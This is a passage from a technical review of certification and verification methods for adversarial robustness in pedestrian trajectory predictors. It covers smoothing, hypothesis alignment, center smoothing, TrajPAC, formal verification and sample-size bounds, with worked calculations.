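Position noise cut Trajectron++'s error under the smallest attack by 72% on rounD but only 4% on L-GAP. Without an attack, the noise almost tripled the error on rounD but did not increase it on L-GAP.

Smoothing consistently improves robustness when Trajectron++ is paired with position noise and ADAPT with control noise. Schumann and colleagues draw this conclusion about smoothing in general, but with the pairings swapped, smoothing can add more error than the attack does. Under the same attack on rounD, ADAPT had an error of 1.582 m with position noise and 0.655 m without smoothing. Control noise with σ = 1 m raised the error of Trajectron++ on rounD from 4.989 to 10.604 m. Someone who has to choose the noise before seeing any attack results can't count on picking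 the better type.

Of the defences tested on rounD, training Trajectron++ on tracks with added control noise gave the lowest smoothed error under both the smallest and the largest attack. Training with σ = 0.25 m gave an error of 0.487 m under the smallest attack, and training with σ = 0.5 m gave 0.930 m under the largest. The clean errors of these two versions were 0.376 and 0.498 m. For ADAPT, training with control noise raised the smoothed error at every noise level.

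It is hard to tell from these figures whether averaging merged different behaviours, because Schumann and colleagues do not report K or say whether their ADE is that of the best trajectory or an average over all K. At the street corner, with the pedestrian going left and 20 draws split evenly, merging the trajectories leaves the average endpoint error at 3 m but raises the best-of-20 error from 0 to about 1.75 m (own calculation). Averaging several runs also tends to reduce an average error even without noise, because the error of a mean trajectory is never larger than the mean error of the trajectories in it. The experiments do not include an average of 20 runs on the same unmodified input, which would separate this effect from that of the noise.

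Schumann and colleagues also don't specify whether the attack targeted the smoothed predictor or only the original one. The numbers therefore measure resistance to one family of attacks but don't establish any bound. An attack designed to work through the noise and the averaging might be more effective.

### Rules that restore the order

One can relabel the hypotheses of each run before combining them. The lemma still applies if the relabelling uses only that run's own noisy input and outputs, because the predictor and the relabelling rule together are then also a function of the noisy input (own argument). The lemma does not cover a rule that compares the runs with one another or with the original input.

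Object detectors have a worse version of the same problem because they return a list of boxes in no particular order and of varying length. Chiang and colleagues tried two rules for ordering the boxes. Sorting orders the boxes of each run by either the detector's confidence or location. Binning first divides them by label or by position in a 3 × 3 grid, then sorts within each bin. Both rules fill empty places with infinity so that every run yields a list of the same length. The scores below are average precision for YOLOv3, which scored 48.66% before smoothing.

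| Bins | Sorted by | Smoothed score | Certified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | confidence | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| None | location | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Label | location | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Location and label | location | 32.04% | 4.18% |

Better alignment more than tripled the certified score without any change to the detector. Sorting alone helped little, for a reason that the corner example illustrates. Sorted from left to right, the four endpoints are −3.2, −2.8, 2.8 and 3.2, so swapping indices alone no longer matters. But if the hypothesis at 3.2 strays to −9, the other three each move up one place, and the third output jumps from 2.8 to −2.8. Separate bins for the left and right streets would confine the disturbance. The left bin would have an extra entry and the right bin would have an empty place, but the hypothesis at 2.8 would remain first in its bin (own example).

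Fixed anchors build such bins into the predictor. An anchor is a reference path, such as a left turn at walking pace, and the k-th output can adjust the k-th anchor but must stay close to it. Someone has to choose the anchors in advance, and the forecast omits any behaviour without one. Anchors can rotate with the pedestrian's heading, as long as each run takes the heading from its own noisy track.

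Latent codes are a looser version of the same idea. Instead of drawing one of the 25 settings of Trajectron++ at random, one could run the model once for each setting and keep the most likely trajectory from each run. This gives 25 numbered outputs, though a setting need not represent the same behaviour on every input. A perturbation would also shift the probabilities of the settings, which need a separate bound. The bound for means applies to them without clamping, because a probability already lies between 0 and 1. If a setting has an average probability of 45% over the noisy runs, a perturbation of half a σ can move that average only within the range from 27% to 65% (own calculation).

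### Matching and clustering

Matching by assignment requires no anchors. It pairs each run's hypotheses one to one with a reference set of K hypotheses so that the total distance is as small as possible. For K = 20, a computer does this almost instantly. Choosing the reference is harder, because a reference that comes from the observed track changes with the perturbation, like the regions in clustered smoothing. The change is harmless if it only renumbers the reference hypotheses, but if the new reference lacks a behaviour, the pairing may group the hypotheses differently (own argument).

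The 2024 version of the box method avoids this by using the true future as the reference. For each noisy run, Bahari and colleagues kept only the hypothesis closest to the true future, then took the median of those they kept. In the example with two outputs and a true endpoint at +2, this picks the right-hand hypothesis every time, whatever its number, and the box stays narrow for any ρ. The reference is also the same for every perturbed input, so the bound is valid, but the method works only on recordings, where the true future is known.

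Clustering drops the one-to-one pairing, so different runs may contribute different numbers of hypotheses to a behaviour. Figueiredo and colleagues tested their clustered smoothing on L-GAP with TrajFlow, a predictor that draws trajectories at random. They used hand-written rules about the endpoint to sort the predictions into "stay" and "go". In a simulated decision over 200 inputs, a car drove on only if the smoothed predictor assigned a probability above 95% to the other vehicle staying. The decision counted as risky if that vehicle had gone.

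The share of risky decisions was 2.5% with clustering, 7.5% with a plain mean and 16.5% with a trimmed mean. The trimmed mean probably did worst because trimming removes the minority behaviour, which turns a likely "stay" into a certain one. These rates do not count needless waiting, so a car that always waited would score zero.

Clustering also preserved more of the original forecast. Figueiredo and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another. The average distance from the unsmoothed noisy predictions was 3.80 with clustering, 4.70 with the mean and 5.18 with the trimmed mean. They found the same merging in a drone controller that had to choose between two gaps in a row of obstacles, where averaging the two routes steers the drone into the obstacle between them. In one simulation of 100 flights, the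 original controller crashed 36 times, the trimmed mean 41 times and the clustered version 10 times.

The guarantee weakens as the number of clusters grows, which Figueiredo and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose that 90% of the noisy outputs lie in the certified regions and the perturbation is half a σ. With one region, the lemma guarantees that 78% remain. With two regions of 45% each, it guarantees 27% for each, or 53% in total, and with four equal regions only 42% in total (own calculations). The total falls because bounding the regions separately allows the perturbation to be the worst one for every region at once, which no single perturbation can be. However, each region's bound guarantees a minimum probability for one behaviour, which neither boxes nor pure robustness does.

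### One centre for the whole set

Center smoothing, by Kumar and Goldstein, needs no correspondence between hypotheses at all. It treats everything that one run returns as a single point in a space of possible outputs and requires only a distance d between two such points. For trajectories, a point would be a set of K hypotheses. The procedure would then run as follows:

1. Run the predictor on n noisy copies of the input to get n sets.
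2. Choose the set with the smallest median distance to the others. Call that distance r.
3. Draw n fresh copies and count how many of their sets lie within r of the chosen one. Abstain if the share is too far below one half.
4. Draw m more copies and measure the distance from each of their sets to the chosen one.
5. Take the quantile of these distances at level Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + R/σ), plus a small allowance for sampling error, and call it Q. The margin Δ covers the error in the choice of centre.

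For every perturbation of up to R, the returned set then moves by at most 3Q.

Kumar and Goldstein used n = 10,000, m = 1,000,000 and Δ = 0.05, with an overall confidence of 99%. At these settings the procedure abstains if fewer than about 47% of the sets in step 3 lie within r. For R/σ = 1.25, Q is the 91.7th percentile of the distances, compared with the 89.4th for a median box (own calculations).

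The proof is the same as the earlier one for the distance from the truth, except that the ball of radius Q around the chosen set replaces the ball of radius s around the true future. By the lemma, this ball still contains more than half of the noisy sets when the input is perturbed, so the bound is 2Q for an exact centre and 3Q for a centre chosen from the sampled sets.

The method returns K trajectories that were predicted together in a single run, unlike a median that mixes coordinates from different runs. It also does not use the true future, so a car with enough computing time could apply it to its own measurements.

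Kumar and Goldstein tested center smoothing on face detection, image generation and image reconstruction. For the face detector, the guaranteed overlap between the original and the perturbed face box was above 80% for the median test image at R/σ = 2. Computing each certificate took one to three minutes. Nobody appears to have applied the method to sets of trajectories yet.

### Distances that qualify

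The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C). The Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any hypothesis in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other set, obeys it. If every hypothesis in A has a neighbour in B within distance a, and every hypothesis in B has one in C within distance b, then every hypothesis in A has one in C within distance a + b. The same holds in the other direction. A certificate of 3Q in this distance means that the smoothed predictor has two-sided robustness with threshold 3Q.

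The Chamfer distance replaces the largest nearest-neighbour distance by the average in each direction and adds the two averages. It is popular for comparing sets of points, but it fails here. Let set A have 20 hypotheses in the left street, set B 19 on the left and one on the right, and set C one on the left and 19 on the right, with the streets 6 m apart and all endpoints in a street identical. The Chamfer distance is 6/20 = 0.3 m from A to B and zero from B to C, but 5.7 m from A to C. Kumar and Goldstein do allow a distance that obeys the inequality up to a constant factor γ, in which case the bound grows from 3Q to γ(1 + 2γ)Q. In this example γ is at least 19, which makes the bound at least 741Q. (Own derivation.)

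The average distance under the best one-to-one pairing also qualifies, because chaining a pairing of A with B and a pairing of B with C gives a pairing of A with C. The next table compares this distance with the Hausdorff distance for the four endpoints at the corner (own calculations).

| Effect of a perturbation | New endpoints (m) | Hausdorff (m) | Average under the best pairing (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
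| Small shift | −3.0, −2.6, 3.0, 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Index swap | 2.8, 3.2, −3.2, −2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Left vanishes | 2.6, 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| One hypothesis strays | −3.2, −2.8, 2.8, 9.0 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Left thins out | −3.0, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

The Hausdorff distance reflects the full size of any lost behaviour but does not depend on how many hypotheses describe it. The pairing distance does depend on that number, but it averages over the hypotheses, which dilutes a large change in any one of them. With K = 20, a certified average of 0.5 m would still allow one hypothesis to move by 10 m if the others stayed put.

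Whether center smoothing beats output boxes depends on how often the indices swap. In the example with two outputs, if the two endpoints vary independently by 0.5 m and R/σ = 1.25, Q in Hausdorff distance is about 0.96 m for any ρ. The set can then move by at most 1.9 m with an exact centre, or 2.9 m with the practical one. The median box reaches 0.6 m from its median without swaps, but 3.9 m with ρ = 25%. Center smoothing is therefore worse for a predictor with stable numbering and better for one without. With 20 well-separated hypotheses that vary independently, Q rises to 1.4 m and the practical bound to 4.2 m, because the Hausdorff distance follows the worst hypothesis in each run. If all the hypotheses shifted together, the bound would be 2.4 m. (Own calculations, ignoring sampling error.)

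Samplers add another difficulty, because a run of 20 draws can miss a rare behaviour by chance. If 5% of draws cross to the left, 36% of runs contain no left-hand crossing. At R/σ = 1.25, any behaviour with a probability between about 0.6% and 10.6% is present in some runs and missing from others often enough to raise Q to the distance between the streets. The pairing distance is less affected, because one missing draw out of 20 adds only 6/20 = 0.3 m (own calculations).

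## Verifying the predictor without changing it

A smoothing certificate covers only the smoothed model, but the original model may be the one already running in a car. TrajPAC, the first verification method for trajectory predictors, examines the original model directly. Its guarantee is weaker because it allows exceptions for a small share of the perturbed inputs.

### An affine model of the error

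Zhang and colleagues adapted TrajPAC from DeepPAC, which Li, Sun and colleagues (2021) introduced for image classifiers in *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning*. Both tools treat the network as a black box. Near one input, they approximate its behaviour by an affine function, which is a constant plus a weighted sum of the changes to the input. To check label robustness, TrajPAC takes five steps:

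1. Draw M inputs uniformly from the box in which every observed coordinate, including those of the neighbours, lies within r of its recorded value.
2. Run the predictor on each input and compute its error.
3. Fit an affine function β + Σ αᵢδᵢ to these errors, where δᵢ is the change in coordinate i. A linear program finds the coefficients that make the largest discrepancy over the M samples as small as possible. That discrepancy is the margin λ.
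4. Compute the largest value of the affine function in the box, which is β + r Σ |αᵢ|, and add λ.
5. If the total is below s, answer "yes". Otherwise, look for a counterexample among the samples and at the corner of the box where the affine function is largest. Answer "no" if one of these inputs has an error above s, and "unknown" if none does.

For pure robustness, step 2 measures the distance from an unperturbed prediction instead.

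Step 4 can reveal dangers that random sampling misses. Suppose that a lone pedestrian's 16 coordinates all matter equally. The error is 0.4 m without a perturbation, and moving any one coordinate to its limit in the harmful direction adds 0.05 m. The worst case is then 0.4 + 16 × 0.05 = 1.2 m. Random inputs rarely push most coordinates in the harmful direction, so the largest error among 4,300 of them would typically be about 0.8 m. A test that only counted failures would pass this predictor at s = 1 m. The affine function fits the error exactly, so λ is zero and step 4 gives the correct 1.2 m. (Own calculations.)

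Li and colleagues found this weakness in real classifiers. PROVERO, a tool that tests robustness from samples without fitting a model, mostly accepted perturbations of more than 100 brightness levels out of 255, although a standard gradient attack succeeded with smaller ones. DeepPAC's radii were mostly larger than those a formal verifier could prove and smaller than those at which the attack succeeded.

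### What the theorem promises

The margin λ covers all the samples, but other inputs in the box may lie outside it. The theorem in *TrajPAC* limits how many. For a pedestrian with T_obs observed positions and N neighbours, it requires

M ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 2T_obs(N + 1) + 1).

Then, with confidence at least 1 − η, the error differs from the affine function by more than λ with probability at most ε. This probability is over inputs drawn uniformly from the box and over the predictor's random numbers. Such a guarantee is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Here η bounds the chance that the samples were misleading, and ε bounds the share of exceptions otherwise.

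For ε = η = 0.01 and 8 observed positions, the formula gives 200 × (4.6 + 16 + 1) ≈ 4,300 samples with no neighbours and 200 × (4.6 + 80 + 1) ≈ 17,100 with four neighbours. The count does not depend on the number of hypotheses or the size of the network.

The number of coordinates does, because TrajPAC chooses the affine function to suit the samples. If someone had fixed the function and λ beforehand, 459 samples without a violation would be enough, since 0.99⁴⁵⁹ ≈ 0.01. Each fitted coefficient makes it easier to match the samples by chance, and the formula compensates with 2/ε = 200 more of them. Li and colleagues also count λ as a fitted quantity, which would add another 200. Higher confidence is cheap by comparison: lowering η from 1% to one in a million adds only about 1,800 samples, while lowering ε to 0.1% multiplies the total by ten. (Own calculations.)

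### Room for an attacker

An attacker doesn't draw perturbations uniformly, so exceptions that fill only 1% of the box can matter a great deal. In 16 dimensions, a cube centred in the box, with sides three quarters as long, has only 0.75¹⁶ ≈ 1% of its volume. So with r = 0.03 m, the theorem would still hold if every perturbation of up to 2.2 cm per coordinate were harmful. With four neighbours, and therefore 80 coordinates, the figure is 2.8 cm (own calculations).

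A "yes" supports a somewhat stronger statement, because it requires every sample in the fit to be safe. The experiments used 12,000 samples in the final fit for most predictors. If more than 0.04% of the box were unsafe, that many samples would include an unsafe one at least 99% of the time. The cube that could be entirely unsafe then shrinks to 1.8 cm for a lone pedestrian and 2.7 cm with four neighbours (own derivation).

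Failures near the corners of the box are a more realistic concern than failures that occur only for small perturbations. Attacks that push all 16 coordinates at least 80% of the way to their limits, each in its harmful direction, occupy 10⁻¹⁶ of the box's volume. Random samples will practically never reach them, so a conclusion that the predictor is safe there depends on whether the affine function extrapolates correctly. TrajPAC runs the predictor at the most suspicious corner only when the bound exceeds s. Zhang and colleagues skip this check after a "yes" because a counterexample would not contradict the PAC guarantee. The check would take only one run, though, and seems worth doing (own argument).

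### Four predictors on sixty cases

Zhang and colleagues tested Trajectron++, MemoNet, AgentFormer and MID on three trajectories from each of the five ETH/UCY scenes, with r = 0.03 m and ε = η = 0.01. To keep the linear program small, they used a first batch of up to 30,000 samples to find the most influential coordinates, then used a second batch to refit only the coefficients of those coordinates. The theorem applies only to the second batch, whose 12,000 samples allow 54 refitted coefficients. MID takes about seven seconds per sample, so its second batch had only 3,000 samples, enough for 9 coefficients (own calculations).

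TrajPAC found counterexamples to label robustness in at least 27 of the 60 cases: 13 for AgentFormer, 8 for MID, 4 for Trajectron++ and 2 for MemoNet. It found at least five counterexamples to pure robustness, three of them for AgentFormer. Most of the other verdicts were "yes", and some were "unknown". Accuracy on clean inputs does not explain the ranking, since MID had the lowest average error (0.30 m) and Trajectron++ the highest (0.43 m).

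For one pedestrian, Zhang and colleagues also varied the radius. The table shows label robustness with s = 1 m. Some of the verdicts can be derived from the figures using the rule in step 5.

| Predictor | r (m) | Largest sampled error (m) | Error on the adversarial input (m) | Upper bound (m) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoNet | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.98 | yes |
| MemoNet | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 1.12 | unknown |
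| MemoNet | 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.49 | no |
| Trajectron++ | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 1.01 | unknown |
| Trajectron++ | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.07 | unknown |
| Trajectron++ | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.12 | unknown |

Trajectron++ falls about a centimetre short of a "yes" at the smallest radius. Its bound rises by only 0.11 m when the radius more than triples, so the perturbation probably accounts for little of the margin. Trajectron++ samples new hypotheses in every run, so its best-of-20 error varies even on the same input. No function of the input can reproduce that variation, so λ has to cover it (own argument).

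The same randomness can also cause a "no". Suppose that, even on the unperturbed input, all 20 draws miss together in one run out of 10,000. A batch of 12,000 runs then has a 70% chance of containing at least one such miss (own calculation). TrajPAC would report it as a counterexample, although the perturbation did no harm and the failure rate is far below 1%.

For label robustness, the upper bound exceeded the largest sampled error by an average of 0.20 m for MemoNet, 0.24 m for Trajectron++ and MID, and 0.38 m for AgentFormer. For pure robustness, the average difference was between 0.06 and 0.16 m. The true worst case may lie anywhere between the largest sampled error and the upper bound, or above the bound if the affine function extrapolates badly.

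Zhang and colleagues tested the verdicts by attacking Trajectron++ and AgentFormer with projected gradient descent. No attack succeeded where TrajPAC had returned "yes" or "unknown". This is only moderate evidence for the verdicts, because the same attack also failed, by our count, in about two thirds of the 17 cases where TrajPAC had found a counterexample to label robustness. Trajectron++ failed both properties every time on three trajectories from the Stanford Drone Dataset, and the gradient attack also succeeded on them.

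The fitted coefficients also show which observed positions matter most. These were usually the latest ones, and often those of the pedestrian being predicted. In one scene, however, Trajectron++ was most sensitive to neighbours walking away, and MemoNet to those approaching. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker could use this information to perturb only a few positions.

### Why the best-of-20 score keeps the guarantee

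The theorem covers one random output per input, but the experiments score the best of 20 outputs. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds if one sample consists of an input together with 20 draws.

The argument is correct. The proof requires independent samples and constraints that are convex in the unknowns. Each constraint requires β + Σ αᵢδᵢ to be within λ of a measured error. The constraint is linear in αᵢ, β and λ, however the error was calculated. The theorem would also hold if the error were that of the worst of 20 draws, or a Hausdorff distance between two sets (own argument).

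The allowed 1% failure rate is an average over both inputs and draws, so every input might fail once in a hundred runs, or one input in a hundred might fail every time. An attacker would look for the inputs that fail every time. The fit may also get worse, because the best-of-20 error has a kink wherever a perturbation changes which hypothesis is closest. An affine function cannot match a kink, so λ has to grow (own argument).

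### Objections from the smoothing papers

Bahari and colleagues object that TrajPAC's result depends on the distribution of the sampled noise, that its experiments often need over 30,000 samples, and that its guarantee is only probabilistic. They listed the same objections in the 2024 version of their paper, but still called TrajPAC the pioneering "guaranteed approach" there.

The most serious objection is that the guarantee depends on how the noise is distributed. If real tracking errors are nowhere more than c times as dense as uniform noise, at most a share cε of them falls outside the margin. But for a lone pedestrian, errors spread evenly over a box with half the radius give c = 2¹⁶ = 65,536, which makes the bound useless (own derivation). A smoothing certificate covers every perturbation in its ball, however the errors are distributed.

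The difference in samples is smaller than it looks. Bahari and colleagues compute their output boxes from 100 noisy copies, which give only rough estimates of the percentiles. *TrajRS* uses 10,000 copies with 20 draws each (200,000 trajectories) for best-prediction robustness, and 1,000 copies with 1,000 draws each (1,000,000 trajectories) for all-predictions robustness. TrajPAC's 42,000 samples with 20 draws each give 840,000 trajectories, which is between the two *TrajRS* totals (own calculations).

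Smoothing certificates are also probabilistic when they are estimated from samples. Unless the samples are misleading, however, a smoothing certificate holds for every allowed perturbation, while TrajPAC's guarantee still has exceptions. The property that *TrajRS* certifies is more lenient, though. It requires only half of the noisy runs at each perturbed input to be safe, whereas a "yes" from TrajPAC means that at least 99% of uniformly perturbed runs are safe. In the all-predictions version of *TrajRS*, a run counts as safe if, with high confidence, at least 99% of its draws are within s.

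Zhang and colleagues, some of whom also developed TrajPAC, add in *TrajRS* that TrajPAC can at best give a lower bound on the robust radius of the base predictor, while smoothing gives an exact radius for the smoothed one. The smoothing radius is not exact, because a particular smoothed predictor may be robust far beyond the radius that the lemma gives. TrajPAC's radius is not a strict lower bound either, because there may be counterexamples within it. TrajPAC's advantage is that it assesses the predictor as it is, without losing accuracy to added noise.

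### Proofs for K outputs

Deterministic verification also leaves the predictor unchanged, and its guarantees hold without exception. The leading tools use bound propagation, which starts from the limits on the input and computes guaranteed limits on the values in each successive layer, often as linear functions of the input. If the limits on the output are too loose to show whether the predictor is robust, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one.

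For a predictor with K numbered outputs, the user has to define what counts as a counterexample. For all-predictions robustness, it is an input in the box B at which some hypothesis is more than s from the truth. K separate searches, one for each hypothesis, can settle this. For best-prediction robustness, it is one input x′ in B at which all K hypotheses are too far away:

min over k of D(Y_k(x′), Y*) > s.

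Finding the worst case of each hypothesis separately is not enough to verify best-prediction robustness, because the worst cases may occur at different inputs. Suppose K = 2 and a perturbation u between −1 and 1 gives the two hypotheses errors of 0.8 + 0.5u and 0.8 − 0.5u metres. Each error can reach 1.3 m, so neither hypothesis is safe on its own for s = 1 m, but the smaller error never exceeds 0.8 m. A verifier can prove this by splitting the box at u = 0 and using the first hypothesis for u ≤ 0 and the second for u ≥ 0. It can also use the fact that the smaller error never exceeds the average of the two, which is 0.8 m for every u. In general, best-prediction robustness holds if some fixed weighted average of the K errors stays at or below s throughout the box (own derivation).

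Swapping the indices of the hypotheses does not affect the check, because the minimum does not depend on their order. Verifying two-sided robustness takes 2K searches of the same form and does not require the true future. K searches check that each original hypothesis has a perturbed one nearby, and the other K check that each perturbed hypothesis is near an original one (own derivation).

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the standard input format for verification tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A specification lists alternative kinds of counterexample, each defined by conditions that must hold together. If a square around the true endpoint replaces the safe disc, a hypothesis can be outside it on any of four sides, so a full list of the ways in which 20 hypotheses can all be outside has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, entries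 (own calculation). Adding layers to the network that compute the K distances and their minimum avoids this list and leaves a single output to compare with s. A power-grid benchmark in the competition also builds the calculation of constraint violations into the network, because the format does not support trigonometric functions.

Nobody appears to have published a deterministic verification of a trajectory predictor. None of the 25 benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2025 includes one, though several are similar in some ways. The Yolo benchmark, for object detection, requires at least one of 845 bounding boxes to keep predicting the right object. Best-prediction robustness has the same logical form, with 20 hypotheses instead of 845 boxes. Another benchmark checks how far sensor errors can change a network's forecast of the remaining life of an aircraft component. Like trajectory prediction, this is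 regression on a time series.

Bahari and colleagues dismiss such methods as unable to scale to common neural networks. That may be too pessimistic for small predictors. The competition's classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs, whereas a predictor for a lone pedestrian has 16 input coordinates, few enough for a tool to split the input box directly (own argument). Architecture is probably a greater obstacle. AutoBot, for example, relies on attention, the mechanism behind transformers. Several of the competition's benchmarks include transformers, but the one devoted to them uses two models with only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. Its designers also simplified the normalization to make verification easier.

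The competition also shows the risk of inferring safety from samples. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and local optimization. Under the stricter scoring rule, it had 55 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and no other tool had more than five.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version of a verification tool. The tool now handles graph networks, which some trajectory predictors use to represent interactions between people, and time-dependent networks with inputs of varying length. Its applications include power grids, video and medical images, but not trajectory prediction. For networks too large for exact analysis, it can use sampling and conformal inference, which give probabilistic guarantees.

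For samplers such as Trajectron++ and MID, a verifier must also decide how to treat the random numbers. One competition benchmark treats an image generator's random numbers as inputs limited to small ranges. Doing the same for a trajectory sampler would let the attacker choose the draws as well as the perturbation, so 20 identical bad draws would count as a counterexample. Fixing the random numbers in advance avoids this, but the proof then covers only those 20 draws. For MID, the verifier would also have to follow the network through every denoising step, which in effect makes the network many times deeper (own argument).

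## How many samples the guarantee costs

A smoothing certificate depends on a probability or percentile that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. It has to be estimated from a finite number of noisy copies of the input, and by chance the estimate may be too favorable. Every such certificate therefore has a confidence level, 1 − α. *TrajRS* uses α = 0.001, so sampling leads to an overstated radius for at most one scene in a thousand on average. Among its 500 test scenes, the expected number of overstated radii is at most 0.5 (own calculation).

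### The exact binomial limit

Suppose that k of n noisy runs are safe. The usual way to bound the true probability of a safe run is the Clopper–Pearson method. It rules out every probability under which k or more safe runs would be too unlikely, meaning a chance of α or less. The lower limit p is the value at which this chance is exactly α:

P(Bin(n, p) ≥ k) = α,

where Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent trials. For 9,000 safe runs out of 10,000, this gives the p ≈ 0.890 used earlier.

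The equation generally has no closed-form solution, so *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) uses a normal approximation to analyse how the radius shrinks with fewer samples. The approximation is fine for planning, but *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that approximate limits can be too optimistic when samples are few or probabilities are extreme. For example, if every run is safe, the simplest normal formula gives p = 1 and hence an infinite radius (own argument).

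The exact method gives pⁿ = α in that case, so p = α^(1/n). The largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore, as Cohen and colleagues point out,

R = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table shows this ceiling for α = 0.001, next to the radius when 90% of the runs are safe (own calculations).

| Noisy copies n | Lower limit p if 90% are safe | Radius for σ = 0.3 m | Ceiling if all are safe | Ceiling for σ = 0.3 m |
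|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 77.5% | 0.23 m | 1.50σ | 0.45 m |
| 1,000 | 86.7% | 0.33 m | 2.46σ | 0.74 m |
| 10,000 | 89.0% | 0.37 m | 3.20σ | 0.96 m |
| 100,000 | 89.7% | 0.38 m | 3.81σ | 1.14 m |

For a scene with 90% safe runs, going beyond 10,000 copies gains almost nothing. For a scene where every run is safe, the ceiling keeps rising slowly. Reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies and 5σ about 24 million, because copies land in unsafe regions that far away so rarely that only a huge sample can rule them out. Raising the confidence level has a small effect by comparison. With 10,000 copies, lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the ceiling only from 3.20σ to 2.99σ (own calculations).

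The ceiling is partly an artefact of the method. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, notes that n runs have only n + 1 possible counts, so a fixed rule cannot have a failure rate of exactly α for every true probability. When the true probability is above α^(1/n), the rule never fails, so it is more conservative than α requires. Voráček removes this excess with an extra random number W between 0 and 1. When all runs are safe, the limit rises from α^(1/n) to (α/W)^(1/n). With 1,000 copies, the ceiling is then above 2.50σ half the time and above 2.60σ a tenth of the time (own calculations). The bound is valid and never worse than the standard one, though two identical predictors may receive different radii.

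### Radii that only show the ceiling

Several of the radii reported in *TrajRS* are at the ceiling. For all-predictions robustness, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.3 m on ETH/UCY. These are the certified radii in metres for one pedestrian, with ADE as the error measure:

| Smoothed predictor | s = 2 m | s = 3 m | s = 4 m | s = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
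| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The paper describes a one-sided confidence limit, which would put the ceiling at 2.463σ, or 0.74 m. A two-sided interval, which reserves half of α for the upper end, lowers it to 2.429σ, or 0.73 m. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, where σ is 3 pixels, the two-sided interval gives a ceiling of 7.29 pixels, the value reported for MID at both s = 60 and s = 70. The experiments therefore appear to have used the two-sided interval, which is harmless because it is slightly stricter than necessary.

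A radius of 0.73 m means that all 1,000 copies passed. Readers cannot use it to rank Trajectron++ against MID, or to tell whether relaxing the threshold from 2 to 5 m makes either more robust. Zhang and colleagues do say that the radii stop rising at a limit set by σ and n.

Values just below the ceiling also need care. AgentFormer's 0.70 m is what one failed copy out of 1,000 would give, and MID's 6.60 pixels at s = 50 corresponds to three failures. The gap between 0.70 and 0.73 m therefore rests on a single noisy copy. AgentFormer's 0.25 m at s = 3 m is a different matter, because it means that only about 84% of the copies passed, while all of them did for Trajectron++ and MID. (All comparisons with the formula are own calculations.)

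### Draws within draws

For all-predictions robustness, *TrajRS* has to account for everything a sampler might output for a noisy copy of the input, so it samples both noisy copies and trajectories for each copy. It draws 1,000 trajectories per copy and counts the copy as safe if a lower confidence limit on the share of outputs within s of the truth is at least 99%. A second confidence limit, on the share of safe copies, then determines the radius.

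With 1,000 safe draws, the inner limit is 99.3%. One unsafe draw lowers it to 99.1%, which still passes, and two lower it to 98.9%, which fails. A copy may therefore have at most one unsafe draw, and "all predictions" means at least 99% of the output distribution. A planner that draws 20 hypotheses from a distribution with 1% unsafe trajectories gets at least one of them 18% of the time. Raising the target to 99.9% would take at least 6,905 draws per copy, all of them safe, and no number of draws could establish 100%. (Own calculations.)

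The test is stricter than its 99% guarantee requires. If 0.5% of a copy's possible trajectories are unsafe, the copy meets the target but would pass only 4% of the time. To pass at least half the time, the unsafe share must be below about 0.17% (own calculations). Some of the missing certificates may therefore be due to too few draws. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that small thresholds may need larger samples.

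The inner test can err in the other direction too. With α = 0.001, up to one in a thousand unsafe copies will pass by luck, so among 1,000 copies there may well be a wrong verdict somewhere. It isn't necessary to rule this out. Let m be the probability that a noisy copy passes, and q the probability that it really meets the 99% target. A copy can pass because it meets the target, or because it doesn't and the draws were lucky:

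m ≤ q + α(1 − q).

Solving for q gives q ≥ (m − α)/(1 − α). The second confidence limit p is a lower limit on m, so the radius should use

(p − α)/(1 − α)

instead of p (own derivation). The published algorithm uses p directly. The difference is tiny: at σ = 0.3 m, the correction never shortens the radius by more than about 0.4 mm (own calculation). It would matter more if someone saved draws by using a much larger α in the inner test.

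### Forty-eight limits per hypothesis

Output boxes require many percentiles instead of a single probability. A hypothesis with 12 predicted positions has 24 coordinates, each with a lower and an upper limit, so there are 48 limits for K = 1 and 960 for K = 20.

Chiang and colleagues show how to estimate such a limit safely. One sorts the n noisy outputs and takes, say, the j-th smallest as the upper limit. This limit is too low only if at least j outputs happened to fall below the true percentile, and the binomial formula gives the chance of that. For R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.08 m, the required percentile is the 89.4th. The most cautious choice with 100 copies is the largest of the 100 outputs, which falls short only if all of them lie below that percentile:

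0.894¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000014.

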